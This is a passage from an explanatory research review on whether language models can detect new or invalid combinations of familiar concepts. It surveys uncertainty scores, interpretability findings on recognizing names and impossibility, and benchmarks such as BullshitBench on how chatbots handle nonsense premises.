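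For a new combination, semantic entropy would depend on how consistent the model's answers are in meaning. If the model can work out that a cello won't fit in a washing machine, its answers will agree and the entropy will be low even if the question is new, which is desirable because the model should answer. If it makes up a different joint effect for the two drugs each time, the entropy will be high and the system can abstain.

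The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of 0, just like five identical right ones. Repeated mistakes could easily occur with new combinations. A model that has learned to associate Paris with Java might answer all five times that Raul codes in Java, and knowledge overshadowing could also make a model repeat a mistake.

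*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the size of this problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Because the questions are about familiar myths, that figure may not apply to other questions, but consistent errors are clearly a problem for the method.

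### Distance from ordinary text

Another approach compares a question's internal representation with those of ordinary text. A common version averages the vectors for all the tokens and measures the *Mahalanobis distance* from the center of the training data:

Distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the average vector for the new text, μ is the average for the training data, and Σ describes how much the training data varies in each direction. A difference counts for less in a direction where ordinary texts vary a lot.

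Averaging can hide the information that makes a combination new. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which every normal sequence has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while the odd sequences have tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a distance based on the averages can't separate them.

Their method uses learned weights to emphasize some tokens over others, and it separates the toy sequences perfectly. For a model trained to summarize BBC news articles, it raised the average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.99. The unusual texts were articles from other news outlets, Reddit posts and chat conversations. Nearly all of the gain came from the other outlets' articles, which may differ from the BBC's in style or format rather than in how they combine concepts. Each odd token in the toy example is also unusual by itself, so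 the method could succeed without detecting the pairing.

Distance scores can also be misleading when messages differ in length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) found that one detector's AUROC for spam fell from 0.92 to 0.53 when the normal and unusual messages had similar lengths. A test of new combinations would therefore need to use questions of similar length, since asking how one thing affects another often takes more words.

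For hate speech, a distance score ranked the two groups backward, with an AUROC of 0.44, although a classifier trained on the same features reached 0.64. The hateful messages were farther from normal on average but more tightly clustered. The reason is that

average squared distance = (distance of the group's center)² + spread within the group

If the normal group's center is at distance 0 and its spread is 9, its total is 9 (0² + 9). An unusual group at distance 2 with a spread of 4 has a total of only 8 (2² + 4). Saghir's study used small models and didn't test combinations, but the same thing could happen with questions made entirely of common concepts.

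### Likelihood and new metaphors

The last common score is *surprisal*, −log p(word | the words before it), which is higher for less likely words. Unlike a score that rates each concept separately, surprisal depends on context, so it can be high for a common word in an unexpected place.

In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) tested this on metaphors, which are a good stand-in for new combinations. In "The arrested water shone and danced", every word is familiar, but "arrested" and "water" rarely go together. They tested 16 versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on four datasets. Two of the datasets cover the same 15,155 metaphorical words from real English text. People rated how new the metaphors were for one, and researchers checked whether dictionaries listed the meaning for the other. Linguists wrote the third dataset and GPT-4o wrote the fourth,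 using each word in both ordinary and new metaphors.

Surprisal was moderately related to novelty in all four. On the words that people rated, the smallest GPT-2 did best, with a correlation of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.82. Larger models did worse within every family, and the largest GPT-2 reached only 0.37 and 0.78. On the linguists' sentences, larger models did better. The AUROC rose from 0.64 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.71 for the largest, and the largest Qwen model reached 0.75.

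Momen and colleagues think the difference is due to word frequency. In real text, the metaphors that people consider new often involve rare words, and larger models predict rare words better than people do. The linguists' sentences use the same word in both an ordinary and a new metaphor, so they are a fairer test of whether surprisal detects the combination itself. Surprisal does seem to detect it to some extent, but even at 0.75 it ranks an ordinary metaphor above a new one a quarter of the time.

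Showing the model the whole sentence first, with a gap where the metaphor belongs, raised the best correlation on the rated words to 0.50. Training for conversation weakened the relationship in 15 of 24 comparisons, which suggests that surprisal may be less useful in chatbots.

A system that flagged high surprisal would also need to distinguish new metaphors, which still make sense, from nonsense. *Shades of Zero* (2025) suggests this may be possible. In models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, average surprisal rose steadily from probable events to improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones, such as baking a cake inside a sigh. A simpler model based on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens couldn't separate these four categories, so the larger models relied on more than which words occur together.

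Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, got a much worse result when they made the impossible sentence sound more relevant. They compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is unlikely but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake". Every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in at least half of such pairs. In a separate test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training raised accuracy above chance.

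These results are compatible, because a sigh has little to do with baking, while a brake has a lot to do with cars. Surprisal may partly measure whether words belong to the same subject. If so, it would be more likely to flag the question about the cello in the washing machine, which the model can answer, than an impossible question whose words all come from one subject.

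## What a model's internal activity shows about familiarity and validity

Surprisal and entropy depend only on the probabilities a model gives to words. The model's internal activity contains much more information, and researchers have found signals there for two properties that matter for new combinations: whether the model is familiar with the things a question mentions, and whether the question as a whole has a possible answer.

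### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues found Gemma's "known" and "unknown" patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate small network that breaks each of a model's internal vectors into simpler pieces:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the model's vector for one token, each d is a fixed *direction*, each a is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Only a few of the thousands of directions are active on any one token, and people can often tell what those few represent.

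The researchers had Gemma complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored every direction:

Separation score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

For "known" directions, they swapped the two shares. They compared each direction's lowest score across the four types of name and kept the direction for which it was highest, so the direction had to work for songs as well as athletes. They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" direction was active more often on these, as expected.

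A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity directly. To strengthen a direction d, they replaced the activity x with x + αd, where α is a large number. This made Gemma decline questions or invent facts, as described in the first section. They also strengthened random directions for comparison. In another test, they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" direction, and it declined far fewer questions about unknown names.

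These directions came from the base version of Gemma, before its training for conversation, yet they also affected when the chat version declined to answer. Training a model to say "I don't know" therefore seems to use a recognition signal that already exists in the base model.

The signal works partly through *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one token to another. Some heads retrieve facts associated with a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

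This is a poor signal for combinations because of where it occurs. Models like Gemma process text from left to right, so their activity at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The activity at "collecting" is the same in "How does stamp collecting affect recovery from a knee replacement?" and "How does stamp collecting affect loneliness?" The activity at "replacement" could reflect the combination, but the researchers selected their directions for recognizing single names.

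The same study also looked for signs of uncertainty in the tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer, where a model may gather information about the whole question. In a Gemma chat model, one direction there separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same direction was active on statements about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. That score is only moderate, and each question was about a single fact concerning a film, city or song. Still, a direction that can reflect the whole question has a better chance of detecting a missing connection than one that responds to a name.

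### How a familiar name suppresses "I can't answer"

Researchers at Anthropic traced the decision to decline in more detail in a 2025 paper on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models, using *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features (similar to the directions above) strengthen or weaken one another on a particular prompt.

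Declining turned out to be the default:

1. Any question in the format of a conversation activates "can't answer" features.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognizes the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress the others.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When they strengthened the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

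This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any suppression, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

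Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter article for general readers, describes such errors as cases where Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy case doesn't quite fit that description. The model evidently had information about his work on deep learning, because it picked a deep learning paper. It also had information about the paper, but not about whether he was connected to it.

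The question about Karpathy wasn't a new combination, since many web pages list his papers. But the same failure seems likely with new combinations, because their parts are familiar by definition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the default pushes toward declining with a strength of 5, each familiar concept reduces this by 6, and the model declines if the total is above 0. A question about Michael Batkin scores 5, so the model declines. A question about one familiar concept scores −1, so it answers. A question that joins two familiar concepts scores −7, so the model is even less likely to decline, although it may never have seen them together. The four questions above each contained only one name, so they don't show whether the suppression adds up this way.

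The account is also incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity. The researchers were unsure whether the model has any deeper awareness of what it knows or just guesses from the names in the question.

Besides names, a problem's difficulty can affect whether the model answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary result in which researchers told the same model to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model declined to answer, although it normally answers correctly. A feature for problems that are hard to solve contributed to this response. The feature was inactive when they asked for the square root of 25, which the model answered in the same role. Strengthening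 the feature made the model more likely to decline that question too.

The difficulty feature was also active when the model played a graduate student and answered correctly, so it can't cause a refusal by itself. But 25 and 27 are both familiar numbers, and the feature distinguished between them based on what the model had to do with them. So in principle, the same pathway could respond to a problem with a question as a whole, if the model had a feature that detected the problem.

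### Wrong answers that resemble recall

In the Karpathy case, a wrong answer came from a strong association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such answers are harder to detect. Its example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model that relies on this link will be right when asked where he studied but wrong when asked where he was born.

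Researchers gave two open models 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the prompt's subject. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and recorded how much its predictions changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

In Llama 3 8B, existing methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the range was 0.48 to 0.69, so the worst method did no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

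Some of this resemblance follows from the sorting rule, which puts an error in the associated group only if the model relied on the subject as heavily as it does for correct answers. But the associated errors also resembled correct answers in ways the rule didn't guarantee. For example, their subject vectors were about as long as those for correct answers, while the subject vectors for unassociated errors were up to 5% shorter.

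Associated errors were less common than unassociated errors, even for the best-known subjects. In the most popular group, the model answered 52% of prompts correctly, made associated errors on 14% and unassociated errors on 34%. A detector that finds only unassociated errors could therefore catch most errors about these subjects.

It's hard to say which kind a new combination would produce. A question about two drugs might lead the model to a familiar side effect of one of them, which would look like recall. A question about stamp collecting and knee surgery offers no obvious association, so a made-up answer might be easier to detect.

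### Recognizing a name and knowing the facts

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names. Bielik is a family of Polish language models, and the four versions tested have 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Each prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who or what the name referred to.

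The familiarity signal measures whether a layer's activity is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. If a is a neuron's activity, then its share is

p = a² / (the sum of a² over all the neurons in the layer)

and one of the two measures, the *inverse participation ratio*, is the sum of p². With four neurons, the ratio is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 0.25 if all four are equally active. The other measure is the entropy of the same shares. Both require only one pass through the prompt, before the model writes anything, and neither requires any training.

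The better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every category and every model. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer and measure worked best. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels at random, the same selection produced scores of about 0.65 on average. But the real scores were far higher than any of the shuffled ones, and they remained high when Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half.

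The signal seems to reflect mostly familiarity, because it separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well as from invented ones (AUROC 0.97 to 1.00). It may also respond to invented names being odd pieces of text, since it partly separated obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82), although the models presumably knew nothing about either.

Accuracy was a different matter. For the athletes, each model answered every question five times, and another language model graded the answers. This table shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each model got right all five times:

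| Parameters | Famous vs. invented athletes, AUROC | Fully correct, strict grading | Correct on key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

The strict grading made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit, and it counted an answer as wrong if the grader's verdict was unreadable. But accuracy rose steeply with model size under either grading standard, while even the smallest model could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly.

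Many of the errors added an invented achievement to a correct description, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A model that makes this mistake is familiar with both Lewandowski and world championships. As Brzezinka points out, the signal can flag a name that is unfamiliar to the model, but not a false title that the model is about to give a famous athlete.

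Predicting errors about the famous athletes gave inconsistent results. A trained probe scored 0.93 in the largest model, but that model made errors about only nine of them. In the smallest model, under a looser standard that split the athletes almost evenly, the probe scored 0.58. Semantic entropy was better at predicting errors across all the athletes, famous or not, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but worse at recognizing names.

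The models almost never used their familiarity signal to abstain. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, two were refusals and one hedged. The instruction to answer in one sentence probably discouraged abstention but didn't prevent it. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones. It also declined for seven of the famous ones, but it isn't a specifically Polish model and may not have known some of them. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the two families to respond.

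The study also suggests that tests of combinations should use the same wording for familiar and new ones, because a probe could otherwise score well by detecting the wording. A probe trained on questions of the form "What is this city?" scored only 0.64 in one model on questions of the form "Who is this athlete?" When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on one and tested on the other scored between 0.82 and 1.00. Some of the apparent difference between types of name therefore came from the wording.

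### Some relations invite invented answers

The relation that a question asks about matters, as well as whether the model knows the person or thing. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions about invented subjects, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in and who runs "Dalete Systems". They covered 15 relations, with 200 questions for each. Because the subjects don't exist, the right response was always to decline.

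They compared how often the models invented an answer with how *linear* each relation was, meaning how well one simple formula turns a subject's internal vector into the vector of the right answer. For each relation, they fitted this formula on three quarters of a set of real examples:

predicted answer = W × subject + b

W is a grid of numbers and b is a vector, and both are the same for every subject of that relation. They tested the formula on the remaining quarter:

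Linearity = the average of [cosine(predicted answer, right answer) − cosine(subject, right answer)]

Subtracting the second cosine measures how much the formula improves on the landmark's own vector. If the vector for a landmark's country has a cosine of 0.97 with the formula's prediction and 0.03 with the landmark's own vector, that example contributes 0.94.

Models tended to invent answers more often, and decline less often, when a relation was more linear. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. "Which country is this landmark in?" scored 0.94 for linearity, and one model placed Tedoso Hall in the United States. "Who is the CEO of this company?" scored 0.62, though a model could still make up a CEO for Dalete Systems ("Golan Vekstein").

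Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives a model a ready-made way to produce a plausible answer for any subject, known or not. Another possible explanation is that some answers are easier to guess, since there are only about 200 countries but any name could belong to a CEO. Lu and colleagues' checks suggest that linearity also contributes, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations, so they haven't shown that linearity is the cause.

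Among the questions about real subjects that the models answered, accuracy was also higher for linear relations, in line with the results of Merullo and colleagues. The same formula may therefore help a model both give right answers and make up wrong ones.

If the explanation is correct, a familiar subject wouldn't protect a model against inventing answers, because the formula would apply at least as smoothly to a subject with a well-developed vector. The model could then confidently answer a question that pairs a familiar subject with a highly linear relation, even if the training text never stated the fact. Linearity could help predict where a model will invent answers, but because it is a property of the relation alone, it can't show whether a particular subject and relation ever occurred together.

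### Signals about the whole input

Other research looks for signals that depend on how the parts fit together. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary text, which keeps every word familiar but destroys the arrangement. They used sparse autoencoders to count how many concepts were active inside a very small language model. The shuffled text activated more concepts than the ordinary text. In one of the middle layers, shuffling single words activated an average of 81 extra concepts. The effect was smaller when they shuffled longer chunks and kept the words inside each chunk in order.

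They also found that the concepts active while a small Gemma model read an article partly predicted whether its summary would contain made-up details. Using these concepts, they could tell 73% of the time whether a summary would be better or worse than the median. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The shuffling experiment shows that a model's internal activity can change a great deal when only the arrangement changes. But shuffled text breaks the rules of grammar at almost every word. A question about a cello and a washing machine is ordinary English, so the count might not rise at all.

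*Modal categories*, which describe how possible something is, are more relevant to invalid combinations. In *Shades of Zero*, people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rated both as having essentially zero chance. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that language models also represent these categories internally, and that these representations distinguish the categories better than the models' output probabilities do. The representations also match how people sort the same events.

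This is encouraging because, as Michaelov and colleagues found, a model can assign a higher probability to an impossible sentence than to a possible one if the impossible sentence uses closely related words. An internal signal for possibility might avoid that error, but researchers would need to test it on sentences designed to cause the error. The signal still would not show whether an event is new, since many ordinary events have never been described and fairy tales are full of impossible ones.

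### Familiar functions with inputs they can't take

The best evidence that models can detect an invalid combination comes from mathematics and programming. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that have no answer because of a formal rule. One question was the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined because the cotangent is cosine divided by sine, and the sine of −540° is zero. Another was the result of the Python expression (1).startswith("1"). Python gives an error because "startswith" checks how a piece of text begins, and this 1 is a number. Models sometimes answered "0" to the first and "True" to the second.

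In each case, the function and its input are both familiar, but the function can't be applied to that input. The same is true of many of the other questions, such as 84 ÷ 0, the arcsine of 2, or adding the number 5 to the word "hello". The researchers made 800 pairs of questions in mathematics and 800 in programming, covering 24 kinds of impossibility. Both questions in a pair used the same kind of operation, but only one had an answer.

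They looked for a single direction that separates the two groups before the model starts to answer:

1. Record the model's internal vector for each question in half of the data.
2. Find the 100 directions along which the answerable questions vary most, and remove them from all the vectors. These mostly reflect topic and wording.
3. Subtract the average of what remains for answerable questions from the average for impossible ones. The result is the impossibility direction.
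4. Score each question in the other half by the cosine between its remaining vector and this direction.

Across 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the mean AUC (also called AUROC) was 0.939. Scores for individual models on each of the two subjects ranged from 0.841 to 0.993. Without the second step, the mean was still 0.907, so the result doesn't depend heavily on that step. Question length alone scored 0.498, so it doesn't explain the result. The direction separated impossible from answerable questions with a score of 0.96, but hard from easy answerable questions with a score of 0.61, so it doesn't simply detect difficulty.

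Both halves of the data contained all 24 kinds of impossibility, which made the test easier than one with unfamiliar kinds. For example, a direction learned partly from divisions by zero was tested on other divisions by zero. These are also textbook errors that probably appear many times in the models' training data. The signal was already present in base models, which have not been trained for conversation, with a mean AUC of about 0.98 on the mathematics questions.

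Training a model to decline harmful requests doesn't automatically make it decline impossible ones, which may help explain why models answer them anyway. Du and Hu compared the impossibility direction with two others. The first was the direction associated with declining harmful requests. The mean cosine was 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees, so the two directions are nearly unrelated.

The other direction came from the models' behavior and separates impossible questions where the model pointed out a problem from those where it answered anyway. Its mean cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.40, or about 66 degrees, so recognizing a problem and mentioning it are partly connected. This figure comes from only six combinations of model and subject. On those same six, the cosine with the harmful-request direction was 0.13, which is the fairer figure to compare with 0.40.

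To test whether the impossibility direction affects a model's answers, they strengthened it in four models while the models were answering. In Mistral 7B, the model pointed out a problem more often than when a random direction was strengthened, by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in programming. In programming, the rate rose from 2% at the two lowest strengths to 12.5% and then 35% at higher strengths.

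However, they ran this test on questions that had good answers, so all those extra objections were mistaken. The result shows that the direction influences what the model writes, but not that strengthening it would make a model more reliable. On impossible questions, they only tested weakening the direction, which made models less likely to mention a problem they had previously pointed out.

The effect also varied among models. All four responded fairly well in programming, but in mathematics some began to produce garbled text before their rate of objection rose much, and Qwen3 14B didn't respond properly in either direction.

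When models noticed a problem, they were more likely to point out that something was invalid than to write "I can't answer" or "I don't know", which they almost never did. Pointing out the problem is the better response to an invalid combination. Searching only for refusals would have missed nearly all the cases where a model noticed a problem.

Other studies have also found that recognizing a problem is separate from acting on it. *Abstention Geometry*, an online post about Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. The weak abstention signals that Nguyen and colleagues measured are consistent with this.

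It's less clear whether the impossibility direction applies outside mathematics and programming. Du and Hu strengthened it on questions about a passage of text, which raised the rate of objections by only 4 to 24 points. When they used it to detect questions with false premises, the AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, depending on the model. The viscosity of a sales pipeline probably resembles division by zero even less than these questions do, since no formal rule forbids it.

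### Why neither signal measures newness

Suppose a chatbot had perfect versions of both signals, one for whether it is familiar with each part of a question and one for whether a formal rule makes the question impossible. For four of the questions discussed so far, it would get these readings:

| Question | Are the parts familiar? | Does a formal rule forbid it? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
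| Would a cello fit in a washing machine? | Yes | No | Answer |
| What happens if I take these two drugs, which nobody has studied together? | Yes | No | Say that the joint effect is unknown |
| What is the viscosity of our sales pipeline? | Yes | No | Ask what the user means |
| What is 84 ÷ 0? | Yes | Yes | Explain that it has no value |

The two signals distinguish only the last question, which isn't new. The first three get identical readings but need different responses, so no rule based on these signals alone could handle all three correctly. A broader signal for whether something makes sense, such as the one in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, might also distinguish the sales pipeline question. It would still not separate the cello question from the one about the two drugs, because both make sense.

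To find out whether a model has a separate signal for newness, researchers would need to prevent a probe from using the parts as clues. They could do this by having every concept appear equally often in familiar and new pairs:

| | Loneliness | Knee replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Running** | In training | New |
| **Stamp collecting** | New | In training |

An additive score can't separate the familiar pairs from the new ones in this grid. Whatever numbers it gives the four concepts, the scores of the two familiar pairs add up to the same total as those of the two new pairs, because each total includes every concept once. If one new pair scores above both familiar pairs, the other must score below both, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe that consistently did better on many such grids would have to use information about the pairs themselves.

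A probe that seems to detect new pairs could be detecting oddness instead, because pairs that nobody has written about on the web also tend to be odd or unrelated. Researchers can rule this out only by choosing at random which pairs the model sees in training. Karmim and colleagues come close to this design with their invented people, but they would need to withhold a random selection of each person's combinations from training, so that a probe couldn't just learn which people belong to which group.

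## How chatbots respond to questions that join unrelated concepts

Several researchers have asked chatbots about concepts that don't belong together and graded the replies. Nearly all of their questions contain invalid combinations, so the grades are little evidence of how chatbots treat new combinations that make sense.

### The periodic table and tarot

The best-controlled of these tests is also very small. Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, wrote three prompts of almost equal length:

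- *Forced fusion.* The user wants to fuse the periodic table with tarot to create a scientific method of prediction, and asks where to start.
- *No fusion.* The user is interested in both the periodic table and tarot, and asks how they compare.
- *Coherent fusion.* The user is studying traditional crafts that use aperiodic tilings (patterns that cover a surface without repeating regularly), and asks which technical factors affect the products.

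Sato gave the forced-fusion prompt to six chatbots, all now well behind the leading ones. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies for hallucination and speculation, from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (entirely invented). In the sample replies that Sato published, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9. It suggested matching elements to tarot cards by atomic number and using machine learning to look for correlations between the cards and chemical data. DeepSeek's general model scored 8, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 7, and o3 itself scored 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2 or 3, because it explained that science can't test how tarot is supposed to work and offered the links only as metaphor.

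Scores were significantly lower without fusion, and lower still for coherent fusion. This suggests that chatbots can handle two distant concepts in one prompt, and even a request to combine them, as long as the combination makes sense.

But the prompts also ask for different things. Unlike a request to compare two subjects, a request to invent a method invites speculation. To separate the two explanations, Sato would need a prompt that asks for a new method based on concepts that do fit together.

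Each chatbot's 15 scores for forced fusion come from only three replies, which o3 graded five times each. The other prompts had only two replies per chatbot. Sato's statistical tests treated every grading as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

The grades are debatable. GPT-4o got its 7 even though the grader found no misstated chemical facts in its reply, so the scale partly measures how readily a model accepts the prompt's premise. The grader also made a mistake. In its reply to the forced-fusion prompt, o3 had sensibly proposed testing the method against coin flips, with about 150 questions in each group. As the grader, o3 wrote that a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65% could easily be due to chance. With groups of that size, chance would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time. Sato acknowledges that people need to check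 the grades.

It is also unclear whether either combination was new to the chatbots. In its reply, o3 pointed to an existing deck of cards based on the elements, and people have often linked aperiodic tilings to medieval Islamic tilework. The experiment compares a senseless combination with a sensible one, but both may have been familiar. Sato suggested trying other pairs, such as law and mythology, but a follow-up review, *The Way We Prompt* (Sato, 2025), discusses the same pairs and adds no new data.

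### Questions about things that don't exist

In an older study, *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots at the time readily answered questions that had no answer. They had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects and mark one of the four options as correct. The models then answered one another's questions, 8,840 in all.

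The models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For half of the questions, the model that wrote the question had first written a textbook paragraph about the concept. On these questions, the models chose the marked option 86% of the time, even though the model answering never saw the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models.

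These rates exclude questions that a model declined to answer. Claude 3 Opus declined unusually often, but it still answered 44% of the questions written without a paragraph and 87% of those written with one. The other models almost never declined the second type. Models were better at recognizing invented concepts when asked whether a paragraph described a real concept than when the quiz included "the concept does not exist" as a fifth option. Ahn and colleagues later found a similar gap with flawed science questions.

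Part of the agreement came from clues in the options. In the questions written from a paragraph, the marked answer was usually the longest of the four, but always choosing the longest would have scored below 86%. *ABCD* (2026) found that models can also pick up patterns from example questions in the prompt, which let many of them score far above chance on nonsense questions in a common multiple-choice format. In a format designed to remove those patterns, several fell almost to 25%. Zhou and colleagues used no example questions and shuffled the options, so that particular bias can't explain their result.

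Most of these questions are about unfamiliar topics, such as a voting system called "Quantum Resonance Voting", even though the names use familiar words. They still show that agreement among several chatbots is weak evidence that a question makes sense.

### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev built BullshitBench, a more recent test that covers many more chatbots, to see whether they challenge nonsense. Gostev works at Arena, a company that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and publishes the test online under the name petergpt. The second version, *BullshitBench v2*, has 100 questions: 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics.

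The questions use real technical terms in professional-sounding sentences, and some mix jargon from unrelated fields. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a blog post about the test, gives the example of calibrating the "pyloric resonance frequency" of a database (the pylorus is the outlet of the stomach). Gostev used 13 techniques to write the questions. Applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong produces an invalid combination, while inventing a plausible framework produces something closer to an unfamiliar topic. A chatbot's overall score combines its results on both kinds of question.

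Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade each reply:

- *Clear pushback* (2 points): the chatbot clearly rejects the premise.
- *Partial challenge* (1 point): it points out a problem but still goes along with the premise.
- *Accepted nonsense* (0 points): it treats the question as valid.

The final score is the average of the three grades. This table shows the share of questions on which chatbots clearly pushed back, according to Arena:

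| Company | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Among other companies' models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did best, with 78%. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 13% and Mistral Large 2%. All these models are at least several months old, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones.

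Arena's claim that OpenAI's and Google's models haven't improved much seems too harsh given a rise from 12% to 48%, but progress has been uneven. In May 2026, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly pushed back on only 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It clearly pushed back on just eight of the 55 questions in the first version of the test, so the result also depends heavily on the choice of questions.

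Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 has far more parameters than Qwen 3.5 and did much worse. Arena concludes that developers can train models to challenge nonsense and that size alone isn't enough. The jump between Claude versions fits that conclusion, although the scores can't show which part of the training caused it.

One of the three graders is a Claude model, but this does not appear to explain Claude's lead. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a longer critique named after the test, checked 8,000 replies and found that the Claude grader scored Anthropic's models 0.045 points lower than the other two graders did. The OpenAI grader, by contrast, favored its own company's models by 0.26 points. The critique also found no advantage for other companies' models that had trained on Claude's output, which averaged 0.65 points, compared with 0.66 for unrelated models. Orbis did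 the analysis with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but published the scripts so that others could check it.

A more basic problem is that some of the questions may not be nonsense. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) gave the example of asking how much of the variation in how often teams release software is due to how they indent their code, and how much to the length of their variable names, after allowing for the project's age and file sizes. Gostev called this nonsense and praised a Claude model for replying that nobody can meaningfully measure it.

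But a researcher could measure all of these things in a thousand projects and run a regression, a standard way of dividing variation among several factors. Indentation would probably explain almost nothing, and the result wouldn't prove cause and effect, but it would still answer the question. Gemini's reply that both features are strong indicators of a team's engineering culture was overconfident. The best reply would have explained how to do the analysis and why it probably wouldn't find much. At least one question on the test may therefore be answerable.

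### Does more reasoning help?

Arena reports that letting a model reason for longer doesn't reliably help it detect nonsense and sometimes makes it worse. Orbis compared 25 pairs of results from the same model with less and more reasoning. More reasoning helped in 8 pairs, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. On a scale of 0 to 2, average scores rose by 0.04 for Anthropic's models and fell by 0.09 for OpenAI's, 0.10 for Google's and 0.27 for those of the Chinese company Moonshot. The evidence that more reasoning doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

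This differs from the results on answerable combinations. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, longer reasoning made models much less likely to fail at combining historical dates. Reasoning seems to make models better at working through a combination but not at questioning whether it makes sense.

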